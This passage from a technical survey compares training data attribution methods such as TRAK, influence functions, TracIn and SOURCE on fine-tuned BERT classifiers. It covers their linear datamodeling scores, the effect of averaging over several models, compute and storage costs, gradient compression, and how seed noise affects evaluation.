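| Empirical influence, datamodels | Yes | Yes | Yes, if every run repeats them |
| Influence functions, TRAK | No | No | No |
| TracIn | Learning rate only | Partly | Partly, without later forgetting |
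| SOURCE | Approximately | Yes | Yes |
| MAGIC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for TracIn describe its usual formula. Garima and colleagues note that one could derive a version for Adam, because the first-order argument applies to any optimiser that takes small steps.

Early stopping matters for BERT because an influence function with little damping predicts large effects in directions where the loss is flat, and a short training run ends before those effects can develop. The optimiser also matters because Adam takes relatively large steps for parameters with small gradients, so it can move far in directions where plain gradient descent would barely move.

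Bae and colleagues tested the effect of stopping training early, using models that were not transformers. They trained for only three passes through the data on a regression task and on FashionMNIST, with 30% of the targets or labels corrupted. SOURCE did best on both. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on both, although they had done better after longer training. With linear models, SOURCE's advantage over influence functions shrank as training continued, which supports the explanation that incomplete training caused the gap.

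Training stages matter when BERT is fine-tuned on one task and then another, such as QNLI followed by the much smaller RTE. SOURCE represents forgetting in the second stage by multiplying the first-stage scores by $\bar S_2$, whereas an influence function can only pool the two datasets. On two image tasks with two stages each, Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE predicted the effect of first-stage examples better than the methods that pooled the data.

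All the trajectory methods require access to the training run, but developers of openly available models often release only the final weights. Quirke and colleagues point out that for such models, these methods work only for fine-tuning, where users can save their own checkpoints.

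## How well do the methods predict retraining of fine-tuned classifiers?

Linear datamodeling scores on fine-tuned text classifiers are modest. The first published comparison, from 2023, used BERT on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The best method scored 0.42 out of 1, and two older methods scored about 0.1. Later experiments tested some of the older methods more fairly and added stronger ones. Two of the most relevant experiments present their text results only as charts.

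### TRAK's QNLI experiment

Park and colleagues fine-tuned bert-base-cased, a case-sensitive version of BERT, on 50,000 QNLI pairs. They used a standard training script but replaced its AdamW optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and trained for 20 passes through the data. They also removed the tanh function that BERT normally applies to the summary vector just before the classification head.

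Tanh limits every entry of the vector to between −1 and 1, which caps the margin that a given classification head can produce. When a model is confident about a query, the entries can be so close to these limits that changing the training data barely changes the margin. Removing tanh prevents this, and Park and colleagues report that doing so raised the LDS. TRAK can also score models with tanh, so they removed it only to improve the evaluation.

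TRAK's scores came from ten models, with each gradient projected to 4,000 dimensions. Soft-thresholding, the optional last step that sets small scores to zero, didn't help on two-class tasks.

| Method | Models used | LDS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 10 | 0.416 | 0.406 to 0.426 |
| Datamodels | 20,000 | 0.344 | 0.312 to 0.376 |
| Influence functions, last layer only | 1 | 0.114 | 0.071 to 0.157 |
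| TracIn | 1 | 0.077 | 0.048 to 0.106 |

TRAK's lead over the other three methods is well outside the error bars. The intervals for influence functions and TracIn overlap, so the experiment does not show which of those two is better.

TRAK beat datamodels probably in large part because 20,000 runs are too few to estimate 50,000 weights. Park and colleagues note that retraining methods can overtake TRAK with enough computation. But the shortage of runs may not be the whole explanation. By the rough formula given earlier for empirical influence, 20,000 runs should be enough for a correlation of about 0.50 if the effects of individual examples are additive. Interactions between examples could explain some of the shortfall, and so could an L1 penalty that removed many weak but real effects. In either case, additive scores can exceed 0.344 on this task.

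TRAK also did better on QNLI than on any of the three image tasks in the same study, where it scored between 0.19 and 0.27. Part of the difference arises because random seeds add far less noise to the outputs of fine-tuned BERT than to those of the CIFAR-10 networks, and noisy outputs lower every method's score.

### How fair was the comparison?

Park and colleagues obtained the score of 0.114 for influence functions using only the last layer's gradients, as Koh and Liang had done in 2017. For BERT, this means 1,536 weights out of about 110 million. When they included more layers, LiSSA, the iterative algorithm they used for the inverse Hessian, either diverged or ran out of memory. LiSSA was also so slow that they scored only 50 to 100 queries, which helps explain the wide interval.

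Restricting the gradients to the last layer turns influence functions into something close to a similarity search. Let $h(z)$ be the vector that enters the classification head for input $z$. With two labels, the margin is $(w_1-w_2)^\top h(z)$ or its negative, depending on which label is correct, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two rows of the head. Its gradient with respect to those rows contains only $h(z)$ and $-h(z)$. The dot product of a query's gradient with a training example's gradient is therefore

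$$\pm\,2\,h(z)^\top h(z_i),$$

with a plus sign if the labels match and a minus sign if they differ. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the representation-similarity baseline from the same study. Last-layer influence functions add the curvature of the head and the factor $1-p_i$. They ignore how a training pair changed the layers underneath.

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, call such restrictions ad hoc. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, divided the trained parameters into 128 groups, and computed the LDS using the gradients from one group at a time. Some groups gave high scores, and others contributed very little. This is a good reason not to judge influence functions by one layer, although the experiment doesn't show which parts of BERT matter most.

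TRAK also used ten models, while influence functions and TracIn used one each. This probably made little difference for TracIn. Park and colleagues averaged it over 20 models on one image task and 100 on the other, and it scored only 0.056 on both. However, they compressed its gradients to between 500 and 1,000 numbers, fewer than the 4,000 they used for TRAK on QNLI.

The training setup may have favoured TRAK more subtly. TRAK ignores the optimiser and treats the final parameters as an optimum. Twenty passes of SGD fit those assumptions better than a short run with Adam, the usual choice for BERT. TRAK's ten models were also trained on random halves of the data, like the models used to test it. To check whether TRAK's success depended on this subset size, Park and colleagues also tested its scores on models trained on 75% of a two-class image dataset. The scores remained predictive, though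 the correlations were somewhat lower.

TRAK's developers mainly used the two-class image dataset to test the method while designing it, so their QNLI experiment was closer to a fresh test than most evaluations that inventors run on their own methods.

### SOURCE on three GLUE tasks

Bae and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT under more ordinary conditions. They kept tanh and trained with AdamW on SST-2 (film reviews), QNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), using at most 51,200 examples per task. As before, they used the margin and trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data.

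The paper that introduced SOURCE compared it with four other methods: representation similarity, TracIn, TRAK, and influence functions with the EK-FAC approximation. SOURCE approximates the effect of an example over the whole training run. The influence functions covered every layer, including attention, except the embeddings and normalisation layers. TracIn used full gradients instead of projections, to make it a stronger baseline. Both methods were therefore tested in stronger forms than in the 2023 comparison.

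SOURCE had the highest LDS on all three text tasks, whether each method used one training run or ten. Across the study's tasks, TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE improved a lot with the extra runs. Bae and colleagues plot the GLUE scores as bars without printed values, so the size of SOURCE's lead on text is hard to state precisely. They give exact figures for small networks trained on FashionMNIST.

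| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions, EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Here influence functions beat TRAK by a wide margin, the reverse of the 2023 result on QNLI. TracIn is well ahead of TRAK with one model, but TRAK is ahead with ten. These are image classifiers trained from scratch, so the figures themselves don't apply to BERT. They do show that a ranking can change with the implementation and the size of the ensemble, and that the 2023 table is not enough to judge influence functions in general.

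SOURCE's lead also calls for some caution, because a "single model" in this study means a single training run, and SOURCE used six checkpoints from that run while influence functions and TRAK used only the last. TracIn used the same six checkpoints but gained much less from them, so extra checkpoints alone do not produce a high score.

Damping is a more serious complication. Bae and colleagues gave the influence functions a damping constant of only $10^{-8}$, to match TRAK, which has none. So little damping can make influence functions overestimate effects in directions where the loss is nearly flat. SOURCE has stronger damping built in, so some of its advantage may come from better damping, which influence functions could also have. In experiments that varied the number of segments, SOURCE could be effective with one segment but usually did better with three, which suggests that following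 the course of training also helps.

A faster version of SOURCE averages the parameters within each segment and calculates the curvature once per segment. It still beat influence functions on RTE. The methods ranked in much the same order when Bae and colleagues changed the share of the data in each subset, except when they removed a single example, where every method's score dropped sharply.

The two studies suggest that a method must use gradients from most of the network and account for curvature in some way to achieve a high LDS. Similarity between summary vectors, the method that takes the least compute, scores poorly wherever exact figures are available. Few other results on text classifiers are comparable. The experiments by Wei and colleagues on BERT and by Heidari and colleagues on RoBERTa, both described earlier, measured accuracy in other ways.

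### Why averaging over models helps

Attribution scores computed from one fine-tuned model partly reflect that model's seed. The LDS compares them with outputs averaged over seeds, so anything specific to one model acts as noise. Averaging the scores from several models reduces this noise, and Vary and colleagues give a formula for the improvement. Suppose that the summed scores for a subset consist of a part that all models share and a part that varies independently from model to model. Let $c$ be the variance of the second part divided by the variance of the first. If one model's scores have a correlation of $\rho_1$ with the retrained outputs, the average over $E$ models has a correlation of about

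$$\rho_E = \rho_1\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{1+c/E}} .$$

For influence functions, applying the formula to the rise from 0.30 to 0.45 on FashionMNIST gives a $c$ of about 1.6, so the part specific to each model varies more than the shared part. Using more than ten models could raise the score only to about 0.48. For SOURCE, $c$ is about 0.4 and the limit is 0.54, barely above the score with ten models. For TracIn, $c$ is about 0.1. Its scores are consistently inaccurate and hardly change from one model to another, so averaging cannot correct the errors that the models share.

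The formula also limits how much the unequal ensemble sizes could have affected the 2023 QNLI comparison. For any $c$, ten models can multiply the correlation by at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. With ten models, TracIn's correlation could have risen from 0.077 to at most 0.24, still far below TRAK's 0.416. Last-layer influence functions could have reached at most 0.36, or 0.50 starting from the upper end of their interval, so the experiment can't rule out that they would have matched TRAK if every method had used ten models.

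Vary and colleagues tested the formula on text, using nearly the same QNLI recipe as the TRAK experiment, again without tanh. They fine-tuned BERT on 400 random halves of the data with 20 seeds each, or 8,000 models, and evaluated TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions and TracIn, but not SOURCE, on 2,000 queries. They plot noise-corrected scores for different ensemble sizes without printing the values. They also used two sets of scores to forecast the accuracy of a larger ensemble, and on QNLI every forecast was within 0.008 of the measured LDS. Someone who has computed attributions from two fine-tuned models can therefore estimate whether using ten would be worthwhile, provided they have enough retrained models for the test.

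Correcting TRAK's 2023 score of 0.416 for the noise left after averaging five seeds would raise it only to about 0.42, because seeds have a small effect on this classifier.

TRAK's improvement from 0.08 to 0.26 on FashionMNIST is slightly more than the formula allows, though rounding could account for the excess. The formula doesn't strictly apply, because the two versions of TRAK differ in more than the number of models averaged. The single-model version used a network trained on all the data, while the ten-model version used networks trained on random halves. Park and colleagues chose random halves because averaging leave-one-out effects over many such subsets gives nearly the quantity that empirical influence measures, which is also close to what scores well on the LDS. Strictly, each model's estimates should apply only to the examples it was trained on, but Park and colleagues found that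 using them for the whole training set worked slightly better.

Each model in the ensemble also has its own random projection, so averaging cancels some of the error from compressing the gradients. This fits their finding that the projection dimension with the highest LDS increases with ensemble size. A plausible explanation is that a low dimension suppresses noise but loses detail, and suppressing noise this way helps less in an ensemble because averaging already reduces it.

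### What a score of 0.4 means for a user

The square of a rank correlation is roughly the share of the variance in ranks that the scores explain. This share is about 17% for TRAK on QNLI, just over 1% for last-layer influence functions and less than 1% for TracIn.

An LDS may be easier to interpret as how often the attribution scores correctly predict which of two random halves of the training data will give the higher margin on a query. If the summed scores and the outputs have a roughly normal joint distribution, TRAK's LDS of 0.416 means that the prediction is right about 64% of the time, compared with about 53% for TracIn and 50% for chance. When predicting the margin itself, TRAK would reduce the typical error by only about 10% compared with always guessing the average, even with the scores rescaled as well as possible.

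Random seeds explain very little of the remaining error. At the noise-to-signal ratio of 0.19 that Vary and colleagues estimated, noise makes up only about 4% of the variance in outputs averaged over five seeds. Most of the error must come from inaccurate scores or from interactions between examples that a sum of scores cannot represent. Attribution methods therefore still have considerable room to improve on this task.

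In practice, people usually want a short list of the most influential training examples, not a prediction of the output of a model trained on a random half of the data. As noted earlier, if effects add up, individual scores correlate with individual effects about as well as their sums do, here about 0.43 on the ordinary (Pearson) scale. If scores and effects were also normally distributed, about 50 of the 500 highest-scoring QNLI pairs would be among the 500 with the largest true effects, compared with five if the pairs were chosen at random. Such a list would be useful for finding candidates but poor evidence about any one example, since about nine in ten would be wrong. These counts are only a rough guide, because true effects are probably much more uneven than a normal distribution.

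The average also hides variation between queries. On the two-class image task, Park and colleagues found that TRAK and datamodels tended to do better on the same queries. Some predictions seem harder to attribute with any method, and a user trying to explain a single error cannot tell from an average of 0.416 whether it is one of them.

The user may also want to know about one particular model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the LDS evaluates attributions for a training procedure, including its randomness, and not for a specific checkpoint. For QNLI, the distinction matters little for predicting how single models trained on different random halves of the data will behave, because using one seed per subset instead of five would lower TRAK's score only from 0.416 to about 0.39. It matters much more when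 the datasets are nearly the same, because most of the disagreement between two models then comes from their seeds.

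## What does each method cost to run?

TRAK took about eleven hours on one A100 graphics processor to reach a score of 0.416 on QNLI. The datamodels took about four months and scored lower. Most of the difference comes from how many models each method trains, but a method may also have to compute a gradient for every training example, estimate the curvature of the loss, store the results, and repeat some of the work for each new query.

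Let $t_{\text{train}}$ be the time to fine-tune one model, and $t_{\text{grad}}$ the time to compute the gradients of all training examples and queries at one checkpoint, including any random projection. Let $t_{\text{curv}}$ be the time to estimate the curvature with EK-FAC at one checkpoint, and $t_{\text{solve}}$ the time LiSSA takes to multiply one query's gradient by the inverse Hessian. The approximate running times for $M$ models, $C$ checkpoints per training run and $Q$ queries are as follows.

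| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Datamodels, empirical influence | $M\,t_{\text{train}}$ |
| TRAK | $M\,(t_{\text{train}}+t_{\text{grad}})$ |
| TracIn | $M\,(t_{\text{train}}+C\,t_{\text{grad}})$ |
| Influence functions, LiSSA | $M\,(t_{\text{train}}+Q\,t_{\text{solve}})$ |
| Influence functions, EK-FAC | $M\,(t_{\text{train}}+t_{\text{curv}}+t_{\text{grad}})$ |
| SOURCE | $M\,(t_{\text{train}}+C\,(t_{\text{curv}}+t_{\text{grad}}))$ |

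The formulas for datamodels, TRAK and TracIn come from Park and colleagues, who treat the compute for fitting a datamodel's regression as negligible next to the training. According to Bae and colleagues, SOURCE takes $C$ times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions, excluding training. For their faster variant, the multiple is the number of segments. With their usual settings, the full method takes six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions, and the faster variant takes three times as much.

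### Where the time went on QNLI

Park and colleagues give these totals for one A100.

| Method | Models | Minutes | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1 | 284 | 284 |
| TRAK | 10 | 640 | 64 |
| Influence functions, LiSSA | 1 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 8.8 |

Almost all the time for datamodels goes to training, so one fine-tuning run took 8.8 minutes. TRAK took 64 minutes per model, including about 55 for the gradients. A TracIn run with five checkpoints would then take $8.8 + 5\times 55.2 \approx 285$ minutes, close to the reported 284. This split between training and gradients is an inference from the totals, but the same arithmetic also gives five checkpoints on each of the study's three image tasks.

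On these figures, computing gradients took about 86% of TRAK's running time and 97% of TracIn's. Park and colleagues also compare methods by the number of models they train, because training takes most of the compute for large models. That is a reasonable rule for training from scratch, but it misstates the compute needed for attribution on a short fine-tuning run. TRAK uses ten times as many models as TracIn but takes only about 2.3 times as long. Datamodels use 2,000 times as many models as TRAK but take about 275 times as long. Park and colleagues point out that gradients are easy to compute in parallel, so extra processors shorten the wait, though not the total processor time.

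The gradients took so long because TRAK needs a separate one for each example, while ordinary training computes only their sum over a batch. For each example, TRAK had to compute 110 million numbers, move them through the processor's memory and project them. The gradient step processed about 16 examples a second, compared with about 950 for fine-tuning, assuming each fine-tuning run made 20 passes over a random half of the data.

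More recent software is much faster. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed its attribution library on Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model. Computing gradient dot products between one query and 1,024 training texts took 41 seconds on an A40 GPU, and a single forward and backward pass accounted for most of that time. If computing gradients for BERT also takes about as long as one pass of training, the gradients for 50,000 QNLI pairs would take about a minute instead of 55. Running TRAK with ten models would then take roughly 100 minutes, nearly all of it spent on training. These estimates are extrapolations, and they assume a faster kind of projection than TRAK's original one.

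Whether it is worth saving training time depends on how long training takes compared with computing gradients. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues replaced 100 independently trained models with 20 checkpoints from each of five runs, and the LDS fell only from 0.355 to 0.329. Stopping each run early also saved training time but lowered the score more, from 0.308 after 25 passes through the data to 0.265 after ten. The *dattri* library by Deng and colleagues includes another shortcut, using dropout to make an ensemble from one trained model. All of these shortcuts reduce training time but not the time spent computing gradients. Taking ten checkpoints from one QNLI run instead of training ten models would have saved 79 of TRAK's 640 minutes, or 12%. If computing gradients took only a minute per model, the same change would save about 80%.

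People who run the fine-tuning themselves can also collect gradients during training. Quirke and colleagues estimate that doing so with their library, Bergson, adds 17% to the running time. Each gradient is then computed at the parameters the model had when it trained on that example, which suits methods that follow the training run. TRAK needs every gradient at the same parameters, so it still requires a separate pass after training.

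### One query or thousands?

LiSSA needed thousands of Hessian-vector products for each query, so Park and colleagues estimated the 18,000 minutes for the full test set by extrapolating from 50 to 100 queries. That works out to 3.3 minutes per query if the full test set is QNLI's validation set of about 5,500 pairs, or nine minutes if it is the 2,000 queries used for the LDS.

TRAK does nearly all its computation before the first query. For each new query, it computes one gradient from each model and multiplies it by the stored training gradients. At the speed of the QNLI experiment, this takes about 0.6 seconds for ten models. The table shows the estimated total minutes, including training, for different numbers of queries. The LiSSA estimates use the lower figure of 3.3 minutes.

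| Queries | LiSSA | TRAK, one model | TRAK, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 59 | 586 |
| 100 | 340 | 59 | 587 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 60 | 596 |
| 5,500 | 18,000 | 64 | 640 |

Someone investigating a single misclassified sentence would wait 12 minutes for LiSSA and nearly ten hours for the TRAK ensemble. The ensemble takes less total time than LiSSA after about 175 queries, or about 70 if LiSSA takes nine minutes per query. TRAK with one model becomes faster at between 6 and 15 queries. LiSSA's speed advantage for a few queries is less useful than it seems, because its times are for the last-layer version, which scored only 0.114.

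EK-FAC takes less compute than LiSSA when there are many queries, because its curvature estimate depends only on the model and the training data. Once the estimate exists, multiplying a query's gradient by the approximate inverse takes little work. On Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues found that uncompressed EK-FAC took 223 seconds for one query and 230 for 16. Plain dot products between uncompressed gradients took 45 seconds for one query, so most of EK-FAC's time went on curvature.

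However, the query gradients have to fit in the processor's memory. Going from one query to 16 raised EK-FAC's peak memory from 21 to 38 gigabytes. If the gradients don't all fit, the method has to process the queries in groups and recompute the training gradients for each group. On a B200, a newer processor with 183 gigabytes of memory, Liu and colleagues could fit 64 queries at a time for GPT-2, a language model about the size of BERT, but only eight for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and four for one with seven billion. For a set of 64 queries, the method therefore had to compute the training gradients once for GPT-2 but 16 times for the largest model.

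MAGIC is at the other extreme because it differentiates through the whole training run, and every query needs its own backward pass through training. In the same experiments, Bergson's version took 1,265 seconds for 64 queries on GPT-2, or about 20 seconds each, for a run of 16 training steps. If the time grew in proportion to the number of steps, one query for a BERT run of 4,700 steps would take more than an hour and a half, and 2,000 queries would take about four and a half months. MAGIC may be practical for a handful of important predictions, but not for routine use on a whole test set.

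### Storing gradients

TRAK can answer new queries quickly because it stores the training gradients, which is feasible only because it compresses them. The 72 large weight matrices in BERT's attention and feed-forward layers contain about 85 million weights, so their full gradient at 32-bit precision takes up 340 megabytes per example, or 17 terabytes for 50,000 examples.

Liu and colleagues reduce this without any loss of information by storing the vectors from which a gradient is built. For one weight matrix, the gradient for a text is

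$$\sum_{t=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}} s_t a_t^\top ,$$

where $a_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$, $s_t$ is the gradient with respect to its output, and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens. If the layer has $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, storing the vectors takes $n_{\text{tok}}(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ numbers, while storing the finished matrix takes $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$. The vectors are smaller whenever

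$$n_{\text{tok}} < \frac{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}} .$$

For BERT's attention matrices, with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the limit is 384 tokens. Most QNLI pairs are far shorter than that.

The following estimates are for one model and texts of 128 tokens.

| Stored for each example | Numbers per example | Total for 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient matrices | 85 million | 17 TB |
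| The vectors $a_t$ and $s_t$ | 21 million | 4.2 TB |
| A 64 × 64 summary of each matrix | 295,000 | 59 GB |
| TRAK's projection | 4,000 | 0.8 GB |

The vectors can also save computation. The dot product of two gradients equals the sum, over all pairs of tokens from the two texts, of $(a_t^\top a_u)(s_t^\top s_u)$, so it can be computed without building either matrix. For one attention matrix and two texts of 128 tokens, this takes about 25 million multiplications. Building the training example's gradient matrix takes about 75 million, but each comparison after that takes only 0.6 million. Using the vectors therefore takes fewer multiplications for one or two queries, while building the matrix takes fewer from about four queries. Liu and colleagues' library estimates the number of operations for each layer and uses the method that needs fewer.

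Bergson can also avoid storing gradients by streaming the training examples past a fixed set of queries and saving only the scores. For 50,000 examples and 2,000 queries, the scores would take up 0.4 gigabytes, and the method would not need lossy compression. However, a later query requires another pass through the training data. Quirke and colleagues recommend a reusable gradient store when there are many queries. Bergson can search such a store with an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds high-scoring examples without comparing the query with every example.

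MAGIC stores training states instead of example gradients. For a run of $T$ steps, the original algorithm saves about $\log T$ states, and its computing time grows as $T\log T$. Quirke and colleagues add a version whose computing time grows only as $T$, but it saves about $\sqrt T$ states. For 4,700 steps of BERT fine-tuning with Adam, ignoring constant factors, the original saves about 12 states (16 gigabytes) and the new version about 69 (90 gigabytes). Ninety gigabytes of disk space is cheap compared with the processor time, so the new version is probably the better choice for a model this small.

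### What compression gives up

The random matrix that TRAK uses to project BERT's gradients to 4,000 numbers would take up about 1.8 terabytes. Park and colleagues avoid storing it by generating each entry when they need it, which ran more than 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks. They report that projecting to as many as 80,000 numbers adds little running time, so a larger projection mainly requires more storage.

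The cheaper kind of projection compresses the vectors before they form a gradient. Liu and colleagues multiply each $a_t$ by a small random matrix $P_a$ and each $s_t$ by another, $P_s$. Since

$$\sum_t (P_s s_t)(P_a a_t)^\top = P_s\Big(\sum_t s_t a_t^\top\Big)P_a^\top ,$$

the result is a compressed version of the full gradient, which the computer never has to build. Compressing both sides to 64 numbers leaves a 64 × 64 matrix for each layer. For one of BERT's attention matrices and 128 tokens, this takes about 13 million multiplications. A TRAK-style projection of the same matrix to 4,096 numbers takes 2.4 billion.

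To measure the drop in accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained three language models for 16 steps on 512 short texts. They repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one text each time and keeping every random choice the same, and correlated the attribution scores with the resulting changes in loss. The times below are for 64 queries on one B200 GPU.

| Model | EK-FAC, full | EK-FAC, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
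| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.66, 17 s, 30 GB | 0.70, 15 s, 8 GB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.43, 447 s, 96 GB | 0.42, 50 s, 47 GB |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 0.40, 3,444 s, 139 GB | 0.30, 126 s, 40 GB |

For GPT-2, compression cut memory use by almost three quarters but saved hardly any time. Accuracy improved slightly, though this may be chance, since the experiment used one seed and 50 removed texts. For the seven-billion-parameter model, compression made the calculation 27 times faster but lowered the correlation by a quarter. One likely reason for the drop is that a 64 × 64 summary preserves a smaller share of a larger matrix. At BERT's size, the main reason to compress EK-FAC is to save memory or to keep the gradients for later queries.

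Random projection is poorly suited to methods that follow Adam's updates, because Adam rescales each gradient entry separately and a projection mixes the entries first. Liu and colleagues instead keep only a random selection of entries. They tested this on AdamW-influence, which carries each example's effect through the later training steps. On GPT-2, the full version reached a correlation of 0.845 in 19 minutes. Averaging ten selections of 8,192 entries per layer gave 0.762 in 28 seconds, and ten selections of 512 gave 0.680 in ten seconds.

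Dropping whole layers is the crudest form of compression and can reduce attribution quality much more than other forms. Park and colleagues tested this on QNLI with 100 models, ten times as many as in their main comparison. TRAK's LDS was 0.589 with gradients from the full network but 0.195 when they replaced those gradients with the vectors entering the last layer.

Fine-tuning with LoRA also avoids large gradients. Rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each of BERT's 12 layers have 295,000 trainable parameters, as many as there are numbers in the 64 × 64 summaries, so their gradients need no compression. But LoRA produces a different model, so scores for a LoRA classifier do not necessarily explain the predictions of a fully fine-tuned one.

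### Comparing the software

Liu and colleagues report that their library is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor, but the advantage varies widely with the settings. On four H200 processors, it processed 337 texts a second when running EK-FAC on a model with half a billion parameters. Kronfluence, an older library for EK-FAC, processed 8.3 texts a second, and Bergson processed 2.9. Much of this gap comes from compression. Liu and colleagues' library used 64 × 64 summaries, while the other two used full-size curvature matrices. LogIX, which also compresses, processed 50 texts a second.

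The differences were much smaller when the libraries ran uncompressed EK-FAC on Pythia-410M with the same batch size. One query took 223 seconds with Liu and colleagues' library, 278 with Bergson and 347 with Kronfluence. Bergson was slightly faster for gradient dot products with compression, at 39 seconds against 41. Choosing a suitable method and level of compression would therefore probably help a researcher working on BERT-size classifiers more than switching between these libraries.

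The same benchmark gives a rough check on the compute formula for SOURCE. Bergson's version used eight checkpoints in four segments, so the formula predicts eight times the compute of EK-FAC, or four times for the faster variant. For 64 queries, SOURCE took 846 seconds on GPT-2 against 171 for EK-FAC (4.9 times as long), and 28,026 against 4,560 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model (6.1 times). Both ratios fall between the two predictions.

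Storing curvature also takes memory. For BERT's 72 large matrices, EK-FAC stores about 380 million numbers, more than four times the number of weights in those matrices, but they take up only 1.5 gigabytes. Memory becomes a serious limit for larger models. On one machine with eight A100s, Quirke and colleagues could run gradient dot products on a model with 72 billion parameters, but they could run EK-FAC only on models with no more than 14 billion.

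## How much of a linear datamodeling score is noise?

The standard 500 fine-tuning runs for testing an attribution method on QNLI take about 4,400 minutes on one A100 GPU, nearly seven times the 640 minutes that Park and colleagues report for running TRAK. A new task, training recipe or subset ratio requires a new set of runs. Using fewer seeds or subsets would reduce the computation.

Both savings tend to lower the linear datamodeling score (LDS), even if the attribution scores stay the same. Vary and colleagues identify three sources of error:

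- The retrained outputs vary with the seed, so an average over a few runs only approximates the expected output.
- The attribution scores are also partly random, because they depend on the particular models used to compute them and on choices such as TRAK's random projection.
- A rank correlation calculated from a limited number of subsets differs from the one that unlimited subsets would give.

### How seed noise lowers the correlation

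For one query, let $G(S)$ be the sum of the attribution scores for subset $S$, and $F(S)$ the expected output after retraining on $S$. The average of $R$ runs is $F(S)$ plus the average of $R$ noise terms. The noise has a mean of zero on every subset, so it does not change the covariance between the outputs and the summed scores. It does raise the variance of the outputs from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance of a single run. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so the observed correlation is

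$$\rho_R=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with noise-free outputs, and $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio, not the damping constant also written as $\lambda$. Charles Spearman described how noise lowers a correlation in 1904.

Vary and colleagues estimated the median ratio over queries for three tasks. The formula then gives the share of the true correlation that remains with different numbers of seeds.

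| Task and model | Ratio $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 96% | 98% | over 99% |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 image classifier | 3.43 | 48% | 61% | 77% | 92% |

Adding more subsets does not recover the part of the score lost to noise, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for it. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.271 for TRAK, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.004, which they computed by resampling subsets while keeping the same five runs for each. Vary and colleagues followed the same training recipe, so their ratio should roughly apply. Correcting for it would raise the score to about 0.35, an increase some twenty times the 0.004 margin.

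The same correction barely changes TRAK's score of 0.416 on QNLI. Seed noise therefore accounts for about half of the apparent gap between the two tasks.

Within a task, noise shrinks every method's correlation on a given query by the same factor. It rarely changes which method scores highest, but it makes the differences between methods look smaller. Bae and colleagues found that scores improved with more seeds, especially for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE. The formula predicts this pattern, because the same percentage gain adds more to a higher score.

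### Why is fine-tuned BERT so consistent?

The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 started from pretrained ones. The noise may differ because a shared starting point keeps fine-tuned models alike. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) supports this for image classifiers. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights made similar mistakes and ended up close together in the same basin (a connected region of low loss), while networks trained from scratch did neither.

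*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that on language tasks, fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights may end in any of a few loss basins instead of always the same one. If the seed determines which basin a run ends in, two text classifiers trained on the same data could give quite different margins.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared two sources of randomness. They trained small networks on 150 images of handwritten digits, with and without each image, and tested whether that image's effect stood out from the noise. The average p-value, which is low when effects stand out, was 0.33 when the initial weights varied and 0.025 when only batch composition varied. Fine-tuned BERT models start from the same weights, except for the 1,536 in the classification head, so they avoid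 most of the variation from initialisation.

One of their results complicates this explanation. A vision transformer tuned with LoRA gave an average p-value of 0.79 on the same digits, even though only the batches varied. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high value to the model's size. The effects may also have been smaller, because a pretrained model probably depends less on any one of the 150 images.

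It is also unclear whether initialisation contributes more noise than other sources of randomness. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) replicates an earlier finding that networks are extremely sensitive to small differences at the start of training, whatever their source. On this view, pretrained weights reduce noise because they stop small differences from growing.

Even pretrained models can vary between fine-tuning runs. In the same study, the standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 points for BERT-large, so BERT-large had almost eight times the variance.

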